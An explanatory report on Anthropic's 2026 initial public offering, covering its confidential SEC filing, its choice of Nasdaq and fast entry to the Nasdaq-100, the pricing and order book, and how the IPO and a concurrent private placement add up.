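# Anthropic's initial public offering: from the confidential filing of June 2026 to the Nasdaq listing

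## What did Anthropic file in June 2026, and how does a confidential filing work?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of AI models. On 1 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It filed the papers publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

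Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 (O'Brien, *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing*). Its revenue comes from people and organisations that pay to use Claude, mainly for writing code. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

Four days before the June announcement, Anthropic had reported raising $65 billion from private investors in its Series H funding round. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, which valued the company at $965 billion "post-money", meaning with the new cash included. The New York Times' *Anthropic files to go public, setting stage for huge IPO* (2026) gives the valuation without the new cash, $900 billion, and both figures circulated that week. On either basis Anthropic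 had overtaken OpenAI, which investors had valued in March at $852 billion with new money and $730 billion without. According to Anthropic (2026), $15 billion of the $65 billion came from investments already promised by hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, including $5 billion from Amazon. The company also put its run-rate revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $47 billion.

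### The announcement of 1 June

Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. A company files an S-1 to register its shares before selling them to the public. The main part of the form, the prospectus, describes the company's finances, risks and governance for investors. Anthropic wrote that the submission gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC finished its review, and that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. It had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and it did not name an exchange, a date, any banks or the amount it hoped to raise. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported the same day that the offering could come as soon as the fall.

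The brevity has a legal cause. Under section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer securities for sale before it files a registration statement, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories*. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping", and "offer" has a broad enough legal meaning that publicity that builds investor interest can count as one. A confidential draft does not yet count as a filing for this purpose, so Anthropic "submitted" in June and "filed" in October.

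SEC Rule 135 lets a company announce an offering without the notice counting as an offer, as long as the notice carries a disclaimer and otherwise includes only facts from a fixed list. The list, in the eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, covers the issuer's name, the title, amount and basic terms of the securities, any amount that existing holders will sell, the anticipated timing, and a brief statement of the manner and purpose of the offering "without naming the underwriters". Anthropic therefore could not name its banks in June, but it could have given the timing and the amount. It chose to leave them out, probably because it could not control the length of the SEC's review or the state of the market, and so might have missed any date it published.

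By October the company could disclose more. On the day of the public filing, Anthropic (2026) named the Nasdaq Global Select Market and the ticker symbol ANT, and told readers to ask Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley for the prospectus. The number of shares and the price range had not yet been set.

### From draft to first trade

To prepare for an IPO, a company hires lawyers to write the S-1 and investment banks to act as underwriters, which buy the new shares at a discount and sell them to investors. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that had worked on the IPOs of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft. Nusca (2025), in *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*, relayed the report and the company's reply that it had made no decisions about a listing. Reuters described the talks with banks at that point as early and informal. By late March, anonymous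 sources in Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) expected Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to be candidates for the main roles. Anthropic chose Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead the IPO, with JPMorgan also on the deal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. The public S-1 later confirmed the law firm and the two lead banks.

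The draft then goes to the SEC's staff, who check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, not whether the shares are a good investment. They send written comments, and the company responds and submits revised drafts until the staff have no more comments. The first draft must be substantially complete, but the company can leave out financial information that it reasonably believes it will no longer need by the time it files publicly. It can also omit the underwriters' names from its first submission. Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025) points out that this lets a company start the review before it has formally engaged underwriters.

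*Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), the SEC policy that governs these reviews, lets staff review a draft privately only if the company promises to publish its registration statement and all earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before any road show. The road show is the period in which the company and its banks present the offering to investors and collect orders. The SEC kept this condition when it expanded the policy in March 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025).

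The document published that day is still unfinished. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is marked "Subject To Completion" and leaves the number of shares, the price range and the delivery date blank. It also includes a standard paragraph in which the company keeps postponing the date the registration takes effect. Without that paragraph, the registration would take effect automatically twenty days after filing, even if the SEC's staff had not finished reviewing it. The company continues to amend the document publicly. Anthropic had added its third-quarter results by 3 November, when Rijo (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

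One of the amendments adds the price range. Anthropic set its range on 10 November, fifteen days after the public filing (Law360, *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*). During the road show, fund managers tell the banks how many shares they would buy and at what price, and the banks record this in an order book. These orders are not yet binding, because the company may not sell shares or accept offers to buy them until the registration takes effect. The company can charge more if there are plenty of orders at the top of the range, but has to cut the price or the size of the offering if there are too few.

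The SEC usually declares the registration effective on the afternoon before trading starts. That evening, the company and its banks set the final price and decide how many shares each investor gets. The next day, the exchange runs an auction to find the opening price, which can differ widely from the price those investors paid. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, sold its shares at $135 in June 2026, and they closed their first day at $160.95, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The difference went to the investors who had received shares in the sale, not to SpaceX. At the closing, a day or two after trading starts, the underwriters pay the company and deliver the shares.

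The underwriters usually also hold an over-allotment option, the right to buy extra shares at the IPO price, typically up to 15% of the offering. In practice they sell about 115 shares for every 100 in the basic deal. If the price then rises, they use the option to buy the extra 15 from the company. If it falls, they buy those 15 in the market, which helps support the price. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares for $75 billion, and its option covered another 83,333,333, or 15%, which took the total to $86.25 billion. A comparison of two large IPOs can therefore depend on whether the option shares are counted.

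### Why Anthropic could file in confidence, and what investors lost by it

Congress created confidential review in the JOBS Act of 2012 for small companies that qualified as "emerging growth companies". According to Cooley (2025), the purpose was to let them withhold sensitive or competitive information until they were almost ready to market the offering, and perhaps keep it private for good if they dropped the plan. In 2017 the SEC's staff extended the procedure to companies of any size.

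Anthropic needed that extension. The ceiling for an emerging growth company is $1.235 billion in annual revenue, according to Smalera (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1*, and Anthropic had reportedly taken in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. It left the emerging-growth box unticked in its public S-1. The JOBS Act's guarantee of confidentiality does not cover companies that rely on the staff's policy. Wilson Sonsini, the firm that handled Anthropic's IPO, advises such companies to consider asking for confidential treatment under a separate SEC rule, Rule 83. The staff promise to keep drafts private only as far as the law allows, and point to the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets.

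Confidential filing kept Anthropic's rivals from seeing its margins, its largest customers or the terms of its computing contracts during the review, and Anthropic could have abandoned the listing without publishing any of them. OpenAI announced its own confidential submission on 8 June. Within weeks, the press was reporting that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027, with its accounts still private.

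Confidential filing left investors less time to study the company. Anthropic's draft was out of public view for 147 days, and the public then had 24 days between the prospectus's publication and the first trade, which is a short time to study a long document from a company with no earlier public accounts. The earlier drafts become public with the S-1, so readers can compare versions and find what the company changed. The SEC's comment letters and the company's replies come out later, no earlier than 20 business days after the review ends with an effective registration, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, so its letters could not come out before the middle of December, and investors who bought in the IPO could not have known which passages the SEC had questioned.

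Large investors also had more access to the company than small ones did. The rules permit "testing the waters", or asking big institutions about their interest in a possible offering, before and after the filing. Tolomia's *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that in mid-July the banks were arranging such meetings between Anthropic's executives and prospective investors. By late August Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had led several briefings, though people familiar with them said he had avoided discussing valuation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026).

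Small investors had no such briefings, yet many already had a financial interest in Anthropic through shares in other companies. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, primarily from its Anthropic investments. Amazon's shareholders could not read Anthropic's audited accounts, even though the quarter's profit depended largely on Anthropic's value.

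Anthropic could keep launching products and dealing with customers in the meantime, because SEC rules allow a business to make ordinary factual announcements. Financial claims were riskier. The company had published a run-rate revenue of $14 billion in February, more than $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May. AllMind searched Anthropic's newsroom in early September and found no revenue figure in any post since 1 June. The company never explained why, but the most likely reason is caution about gun-jumping. A spokesperson also had no comment on the July report about investor meetings.

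Days before Anthropic's announcement, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said he would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules that set these limits, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). The agency had not updated the rules in more than 20 years, and Atkins argued that companies now communicate with employees, customers and investors quite differently. In early August, Rule 135 was still in the form the SEC adopted in 1999.

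### What outsiders could work out over the summer

Despite Anthropic's silence, the public learned something about its finances from business partners that had disclosure duties of their own. SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on Anthropic. The company had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full term. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly fee to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The fee was therefore about as certain as anything outsiders knew, but the $45 billion total was much less certain because of the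 90-day exit. Anthropic was committed to something closer to three months' fees, or $3.75 billion.

Amazon's quarterly reports contained the other detailed disclosure. Amazon had set up a financing facility of up to $20 billion for Anthropic, to expire 30 months after an IPO or similar event, and had used $5 billion of it to buy Series H shares. AllMind put Amazon's investments to date at $18 billion, which makes $33 billion with the $15 billion left in the facility. Smalera had reached the same total in June using press reports and company announcements, which makes the figure more credible.

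Smalera and AllMind both tried to reconstruct the S-1 before it was public, but they used different standards of evidence. Smalera, writing for the private-markets firm Augment three days after the June announcement, accepted figures that newspapers had obtained from investor materials, and warned that none had been audited. AllMind, an AI-based financial analysis service, accepted only filings, court records, company statements and market data, and treated everything else as unknown. This stricter rule excluded rumour but also some accurate reporting. In September AllMind still listed the banks among the things that no public document established, three months after the press had named them correctly.

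The prospectus later made it possible to check some of this work. Smalera had repeated a projection, first reported by The Wall Street Journal, of $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter. Anthropic's amended S-1 gave the figure as $974 million, as Rijo reported. The leaked projection correctly predicted a profit but was more than $400 million too low, which is reasonable for a forecast the company made before the quarter ended. The projection could not show whether the profit would last, as Smalera had noted, citing the critic Ed Zitron's argument that it owed more to favourable accounting for computing costs than to a durable margin.

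Outside estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments were far too low. AllMind counted more than $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements, or about $225 billion if the SpaceX contract ran its full term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the total in the October filing as roughly $800 billion, and the amended version raised it to $895.4 billion. AllMind's arithmetic was sound, and it had warned that it could not put a firm dollar figure on the company's deals with Google. But because it counted only announced contracts, its total was a minimum, and it came to about a quarter of the actual figure.

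Forecasts of the timing were not much more accurate. In August, Bloomberg's sources expected the public filing as soon as the end of that month, but it came eight weeks later. In early September, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of a listing by 31 October at 88.5%. On 31 October, the S-1 had been public for five days, and under the 15-day rule the road show could not start for another ten.

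## Why did Anthropic choose Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange?

Anthropic appears never to have said publicly why it listed on Nasdaq, so any explanation has to rely on unnamed sources and a comparison of the two big American exchanges. Both offer a very large company similar terms on fees and governance. The main difference is the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq, which is open only to companies with their main US listing there. Since May 2026, a very large newcomer can join within weeks of its IPO, and funds that copy the index then have to buy its shares. Index membership is therefore the most likely reason for Anthropic's choice, but this is an inference.

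### The September reports

Business Insider first reported on 13 September that Anthropic had chosen Nasdaq. According to *Anthropic据悉选择在纳斯达克上市进行IPO* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, Business Insider attributed the choice to only one unnamed person and cited a second alongside the plan to list in October. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic被曝选定纳斯达克，目标10月上市* (2026) adds that people familiar with the matter put the possible valuation as high as $2 trillion, and that the date and valuation could still change. It mentions that a company must list on Nasdaq to join the Nasdaq-100, but it quotes nobody who gave this as Anthropic's motive. 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic选择在纳斯达克IPO* presents the choice as another big win for Nasdaq after SpaceX.

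Business Insider's sources correctly said Anthropic would list on Nasdaq, but they got the month wrong. Trading began on 19 November at an IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion.

In December, Stan (2026) wrote in *US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic’s index entry* that Anthropic chose Nasdaq partly because only companies listed there can join the Nasdaq-100. Stan names no source for this, so it may be a journalist's inference. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) says more cautiously that the prospect of index membership has motivated some companies to move their listings to Nasdaq.

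Nasdaq proposed its faster route into the Nasdaq-100 in February 2026 and put it into effect on 1 May, a month before Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. *Nasdaq sets fast track entry to Nasdaq 100 for big IPOs*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, reports that other index providers were working on similar changes as SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic considered going public. Anthropic could therefore have weighed the new rule when it picked an exchange, but the dates don't show whether the rule influenced its choice.

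### What the two exchanges could offer

Listing fees are very unlikely to have decided the choice. In recent years, both exchanges' published fees have come to less than a million dollars a year even for the largest companies, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. The exchanges' governance rules also differ little. Both normally require a majority of independent directors and an independent audit committee, accept companies with several classes of shares, and excuse "controlled companies" from some of the requirements.

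The exchanges differ more substantially in how they run the opening auction. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a human market maker on the trading floor oversees the first trade and can buy or sell with the firm's own money to smooth it. Nasdaq gathers the orders electronically, and the lead bank helps decide when the stock is ready to trade. In a very large IPO, the volume of orders can delay the opening or confuse the pricing on either exchange. Nasdaq had a technical failure on Facebook's first day of trading in 2012, according to 凤凰网科技. But by September 2026, Anthropic's bankers could study a more recent case, SpaceX, which had begun trading on Nasdaq three months earlier.

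Exchanges also offer companies publicity and a reputation by association. Nasdaq put Anthropic's logo on its tower in Times Square on the day of the listing. The NYSE dates from 1792 and has the better-known building. *Why GM and Hilton are ditching the NYSE for Nasdaq* (Brady, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Brad Jacobs, who said that an NYSE listing helped his companies build a strong brand with business customers. Hilton's chief executive, Christopher Nassetta, argued for Nasdaq when the hotel company announced its move there in October, saying he wanted it to be alongside innovative companies. General Motors announced its own move at the same time, and its shares rose 6% that day. The argument about association was probably weak for Anthropic, because people already saw it as a technology company. Still, most of the companies investors compare it with, including Amazon and Apple, were already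 on Nasdaq.

An NYSE spokesperson told Brady that companies moving from the NYSE into the Nasdaq-100 had seen lower valuations relative to their peers and more volatile shares, and that companies worth half a trillion dollars had moved to the NYSE so far in 2026. The first claim apparently rests on only 21 companies over 40 years. All were established companies that changed exchanges, so the claim is weak evidence about a new listing.

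The terms of any NYSE bid for Anthropic are not public. The Particle News summary lists the NYSE 100, an index of large NYSE companies, among the indexes moving toward faster entry, which is the closest thing to a response to Nasdaq. Quick admission to that index would be worth as much to an issuer as quick admission to the Nasdaq-100 only if the funds tracking it held as much money.

Nasdaq was far ahead of the NYSE in listings by the time Anthropic joined it. Reuters' *Anthropic Listing Extends Nasdaq's Dominant Run Against Arch-rival NYSE* (2026), citing Dealogic data, reported that companies raised about $201.8 billion on Nasdaq in 2026, compared with $20.8 billion on the NYSE. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that NYSE executives were under growing pressure to win the next giant IPO.

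The ratio exaggerates how widely companies prefer Nasdaq, because SpaceX and Anthropic account for most of the money raised there. Without them, Nasdaq listings would have raised roughly $40 billion, still about twice the NYSE total, depending on how one counts the over-allotment shares.

### How the fast-entry rule works

An index is a list of stocks with a weight for each, and an index fund holds those stocks in proportion to their weights. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

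Before May 2026, a newly listed company usually had to wait to join the Nasdaq-100. The index normally requires three full calendar months of trading, not counting the month of the listing. New members could join only at the annual review in December or as replacements for companies that dropped out, and a company had to be trading by the end of August to be considered in December. Under those rules, a company that listed in November 2026 might have waited until December 2027.

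Anthropic would also have needed enough tradable shares. From June 2024 to April 2026, the index required a free float of at least 10%. Free float is the portion of a company's shares that the public can trade, which usually excludes insiders' holdings. The shares Anthropic sold were worth about 5.4% of the company at its IPO valuation. MarketWatch's market value of $1.58 trillion on 3 December implies fewer total shares, probably because it leaves out some share classes or unexercised employee options. On that basis, the float is about 7.5%. Anthropic would probably have failed the old test with either figure.

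In its current methodology, Nasdaq (2026) instead requires a new company to be large enough to rank among the index's top 40 members at the end of its seventh trading day. The ranking counts all of a company's shares, including unlisted classes, which suits a company such as Anthropic with five classes of stock. In March 2026 a company needed to be worth more than about $100 billion to qualify. Anthropic passed this test easily, as it was worth only slightly less than Meta on 3 December. A new company's stock must also have averaged at least $5 million in daily trading since listing, which is very little for an IPO of this size.

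A company that passes normally joins after 15 trading days, and Nasdaq announces the addition after the close on the tenth. No other company has to leave, so the index can temporarily have more than 100 members. For a listing on 19 November, with the market closed for Thanksgiving on the 26th, the calendar runs as follows:

| Step | Trading day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | 1 | 19 November |
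| Size test | 7 | 30 November |
| Announcement | 10 | 3 December |
| End of the normal waiting period | 15 | 10 December |
| Entry at the annual review | – | 21 December |

Anthropic would normally have joined the index on 11 December, but the rule changes the date when a company's 15th trading day falls in the same month as a scheduled review. If its seventh trading day is no later than the review's reference date, the company joins as part of the review. The reference date for the December review is the last trading day of November, which was 30 November in 2026. That was also Anthropic's seventh trading day, so it qualified on the last possible day. The review takes effect on 21 December, the first trading day after the month's third Friday. Had the shares begun trading one day later, Anthropic would have had to wait at least five trading days after the review, until about 29 December.

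Anthropic's low float reduces its weight in the index but doesn't exclude it. Nasdaq counts a company's listed shares only up to three times its free float. If 5% of a company's shares can trade freely, its weight is based on 15% of its listed value. Once a third can trade freely, the limit no longer reduces the weight.

### How many shares index funds must buy

Nasdaq (2026) gives a hypothetical example in its FAQ on the new rules. A company worth $1 trillion floats 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. The index counts three times that amount, $180 billion, which in March 2026 corresponded to a weight of about 1%. If funds tracking the index hold $600 billion, they must put 1% of it, or $6 billion, into the new stock, which is 10% of the shares available to the public.

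Estimates for Anthropic were similar. Inquisitr, citing market estimates relayed by Investing.com, put index fund purchases at roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion by the Invesco QQQ fund alone. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about $4.6 billion. At the 3 December closing price of $121.04, $6 billion buys about 50 million shares and $4.6 billion about 38 million. The IPO, at $83 a share, comprised roughly 980 million shares, so index funds would have to buy 4% to 5% of the shares sold in the offering.

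Scaling up Nasdaq's example gives a much larger figure. The 980 million shares were worth about $119 billion on 3 December. If all of them count as free float, tripling that value gives $356 billion, almost double the value in the example. That suggests a weight of about 2% and purchases of $16 billion, or 130 million shares. The published estimates are probably closer, because the ratio between value and weight dates from March, the index's other members may well have grown since, and Nasdaq can leave strategic investors' shares out of the float. But the gap is too wide to treat $6 billion as a precise figure.

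The funds buy from existing shareholders, so none of this money goes to Anthropic, but the company gets steady demand for its stock. This demand should grow. Most of the shares that employees and early investors own cannot trade until their lock-ups (agreements not to sell for a set time after an IPO) expire. Nasdaq adds those shares to the float at the first quarterly review after holders are free to sell. Anthropic's weight in the index then rises, and index funds have to buy more at about the time that insiders start selling.

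If the $6 billion estimate is right, though, index funds would buy only about one in twenty of the shares that become tradable, and other investors would have to buy the rest. Index membership is a good reason to prefer Nasdaq when the exchanges are otherwise similar, but it would not by itself make up for a serious disadvantage in other respects.

The Nasdaq-100 was the only major index that an NYSE listing would have ruled out for Anthropic. The S&P 500, which far more money follows, accepts companies from both exchanges. A committee picks its members and has traditionally wanted a year of trading and positive earnings first, and Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter would not help it meet the earnings condition. FTSE Russell's US indexes also cover both exchanges. By the time Anthropic listed, FTSE Russell had its own fast route, and it planned to add the company after the close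 on 11 December, ten days before the Nasdaq-100.

### The dispute over speed

Nasdaq argues for fast entry because the index is meant to measure the largest companies on the exchange, and it measures them poorly if it leaves out one of the most valuable companies in the market for a year. Nasdaq says the old waiting period was meant to keep out small or little-known companies, but companies now stay private for longer and are bigger and better known when they list. It also argues that heavy trading in a giant new stock lets the market settle on a price sooner.

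Individuals and firms opposed the original proposal in a form letter that the SEC lists as *Letter Type B*. They objected that cutting the wait from three months to 15 trading days would remove a necessary period of price discovery, in which buyers and sellers work out what a stock is worth. They asked Nasdaq to withdraw or substantially redesign its plans.

The responses to Nasdaq's consultation split along similar lines. According to Nasdaq's (2026) summary, asset managers and index fund managers mostly supported fast entry. Some wanted a longer wait and others a shorter one, pointing to indexes that admit companies in five to ten days. Several individual investors opposed the change in nearly identical submissions, fearing that it would send passive money into unproven or overvalued stocks. The fund managers' support carries some weight because they have to carry out the trades. But their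 investors bear the gains and losses, and a manager judged on matching the index does not fall short when the index adds a stock at a high price.

Nasdaq kept the 15-day period but made other concessions. Its original proposal, *NDX Consultation February 2026* (2026), would have counted low-float companies at up to five times their free float and exempted new companies from any liquidity requirement. The final rule reduces the multiple to three and keeps the $5 million daily minimum. The lower multiple partly addresses the worry about funds chasing scarce shares, but it does not address the price they pay.

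Anthropic's first weeks of trading gave the critics some evidence, because the share price had not settled. The stock opened at $111.50, was still closing below its $83 offer price on 25 November, and reached $121.04 on 3 December. The 50 million shares in the example would have cost index funds about $4 billion on 25 November and $6 billion eight days later. But waiting would not always protect index funds, since one that bought in late November would have done better than one that waited until December. Delay helps index investors only if giant IPOs tend to start out overpriced, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has traded for long enough to show whether they do.

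Nasdaq also has a conflict of interest. It runs both the exchange that competes for listings and the index that gives companies a reason to list there, so a faster route into the index helps it attract listings. FTSE Russell also decided to speed up its own rules, even though its US indexes are open to companies on either exchange. This weakens the suspicion that Nasdaq's only motive was to attract listings, though the conflict remains.

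On 7 December, elected officials from five Democratic-run states asked both providers to delay Anthropic's index entry. Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) reported on their two letters, which are not public. Stan identifies the signatories as the treasurers of Massachusetts, New Mexico, Illinois and Washington and the comptroller of Maryland. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, signed only the letter to FTSE Russell. The officials, who oversee public retirement funds, cited SpaceX's volatile trading after its fast entry. They wrote that fast entry can force index funds to buy "highly volatile, insufficiently seasoned securities" when investors have had little time to judge the company's results or how many shares insiders may sell.

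The officials also objected to Anthropic itself, including its founders' hold on power and its heavy spending commitments on computing. Those might be reasons to avoid the stock, but a few more months of trading would not remove them. The case for waiting is stronger on insiders' shares, because investors will see how the market absorbs them only when the lock-ups expire. The officials also asked both providers to reconsider how much trading history very large IPOs should need.

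Nasdaq would find it easier to grant a general review than a delay for Anthropic. It had already announced the entry date, which funds and traders could work out even earlier from the published rules. Changing the date for one company two weeks before entry would have meant setting aside predictability, which Nasdaq names as a principle of its indexes. Nasdaq, FTSE Russell's owner and Anthropic all declined to comment on the letters, and as of 8 December neither entry date had changed.

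## When did Anthropic list, and how much did it raise?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, several weeks later than the press had expected in September. The company and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. News reports that week gave several smaller totals because the sale grew twice between 10 and 20 November and only some reports included the private purchase.

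### From an October target to a November listing

Since March, the press had named October as the likely month for the listing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* repeated that forecast after the June submission, as did Business Insider's sources in September. Anthropic had not announced a date, so it is unclear whether it missed a firm target or only other people's expectations.

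The public filing on 26 October ruled out an October listing because, under the 15-day rule, the road show could not start before 10 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the start of the road show that day. The shares first traded nine days later, 24 days after the filing. At the same pace, Anthropic would have had to file by 6 October to list by the last trading day of that month, and by 9 October to list before the midterm elections on 3 November.

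Anthropic appears not to have explained why it filed when it did. It may have wanted to wait until the election was over, since its IPO had already become a political matter. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, in October, warning that the offering could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. By the time the road show began, investors knew that Democrats would control both chambers of Congress. Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) lists a possible regulatory crackdown by the new Congress among the worries about the sale.

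But a slow SEC review would also explain the dates, and the stock market gives some reason to prefer this explanation. The Nasdaq-100 peaked in early October and had lost 13% by 18 November, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). A company ready to file in early October would have had a strong market and little obvious reason to wait. This is weak evidence, since nobody knew at the time that the market had peaked. The SEC's comment letters may show how long the review took.

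The later date also meant that investors had third-quarter results when they bought. The S-1 of 26 October contained accounts to the end of June. *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*, by the forecasting service FutureSearch, notes that these would become too old for SEC purposes on 12 November, two days after the earliest possible start of the road show. Anthropic therefore had to add third-quarter results before it could sell shares. FutureSearch allowed about a week for marketing and concluded that the earliest realistic pricing date was 18 or 19 November, which proved right.

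If Anthropic had listed in October, it could have used the June accounts, which ended with a profitable quarter. Investors in November also saw the third-quarter operating loss.

At the end of the road show's first week, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Terms for $64.35 Billion Gross Offering* (2026) reported on 14 November that Anthropic expected to set the price on Wednesday the 18th and start trading on Thursday the 19th, if regulators approved. The SEC declared the registration effective on the 18th, and the sale closed on the 20th.

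### The price range and the orders

Anthropic began the road show with 825 million shares on offer at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion. The company was selling 801.4 million of the shares, and existing stockholders were selling the other 23.6 million. The underwriters would also have 30 days to buy up to 123.75 million more.

The range was a disappointment by the standards of the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that some people had floated a valuation of $2 trillion only weeks earlier. AI stocks had fallen in the meantime. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) attributes the fall to concern about valuations, the rising cost of AI infrastructure and the sudden departure of Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. (The $105 billion in its headline is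 in Singapore dollars.)

By Sunday 15 November, orders had nevertheless reached close to seven times the number of shares on offer, as Dina reports. That is about 5.8 billion shares, or $450 billion at the top of the price range. True demand was probably much lower, because the orders were not yet binding and fund managers who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more than they want.

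Anthropic's response to the orders is better evidence of demand. It set the price at $83, 6% above the top of the range, and raised the number of shares by 19% to 980 million. Companies often do one or the other, but doing both in a falling market suggests that much of the order book reflected real demand.

An SEC rule probably limited how much the sale could grow. Rule 462(b) lets a company register additional shares on the day of pricing without a new review, if they are worth no more than 20% of the maximum offering it has already registered. Anthropic used this rule on 18 November. Its earlier plan covered 948.75 million shares, including the underwriters' option, worth $74.0 billion at $78 each, which would put the limit at $14.80 billion. The enlarged plan added 178.25 million shares, again including the option, worth $14.79 billion at $83 each. These amounts are too close to be a coincidence,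 so Anthropic seems to have sold as many shares as it could at that price without going back to the SEC, and investors might well have bought more.

### How the sale adds up

In its closing statement of 20 November, Anthropic (2026) gave the final share counts. Multiplying each by $83 gives the amounts raised before the banks' fees and other expenses:

| Part of the sale | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 ($ billions) |
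|---|---|---|
| Basic offering, sold by Anthropic | 956.4 | 79.4 |
| Basic offering, sold by existing stockholders | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| **Basic offering, total** | **980.0** | **81.3** |
| Over-allotment option, sold by Anthropic | 147.0 | 12.2 |
| **IPO, total** | **1,127.0** | **93.5** |
| Private placement, sold by Anthropic | 313.3 | 26.0 |
| **IPO and private placement** | **1,440.3** | **119.5** |

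Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the IPO money and all of the $26.0 billion from the placement, for a total of $117.6 billion. The remaining $2.0 billion went to the existing stockholders. Anthropic did not name them in its announcements, but Bloomberg identified them as the seven co-founders, according to Dina. If so, each would have received about $280 million on average.

The other totals in the press are based on earlier versions of the same figures. On the evening of the 18th, before the final number of shares was widely known, Dina multiplied the original 825 million shares by the new price and got "at least $68bn", or more than $94 billion with the placement. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) used the enlarged offering but counted only Anthropic's own shares, which gives $79.4 billion, or as much as $118 billion with the option and the placement. The next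 day, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) added the placement to the basic offering and reported $107.3 billion. Each report was right about the terms at the time, but only the figures of 20 November describe the completed sale.

The underwriters had 30 days to exercise their option and had exercised it in full by the second day, after the shares closed well above $83 on the first. Because they had bought all 147 million shares from Anthropic, they no longer had a reason to buy them in the market if the price later fell below $83.

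Twenty-two banks took part in the sale. According to Newsday, Anthropic's existing contracts require it to spend $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months. The sale raised more than one and a half times that amount. It also spared Anthropic, which already had $6.2 billion of debt, from borrowing when lenders were charging AI companies more.

### The private placement

Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 shares of Class N stock to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This was a private placement, a sale to chosen investors that the company does not register with the SEC. Anthropic's closing statement does not break the total down by buyer.

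Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares listed on Nasdaq but carry no votes, except where the law requires them. They generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party, according to the cover of Anthropic's S-1. The seven companies can therefore share in any rise in Anthropic's value without gaining a say in how it is run.

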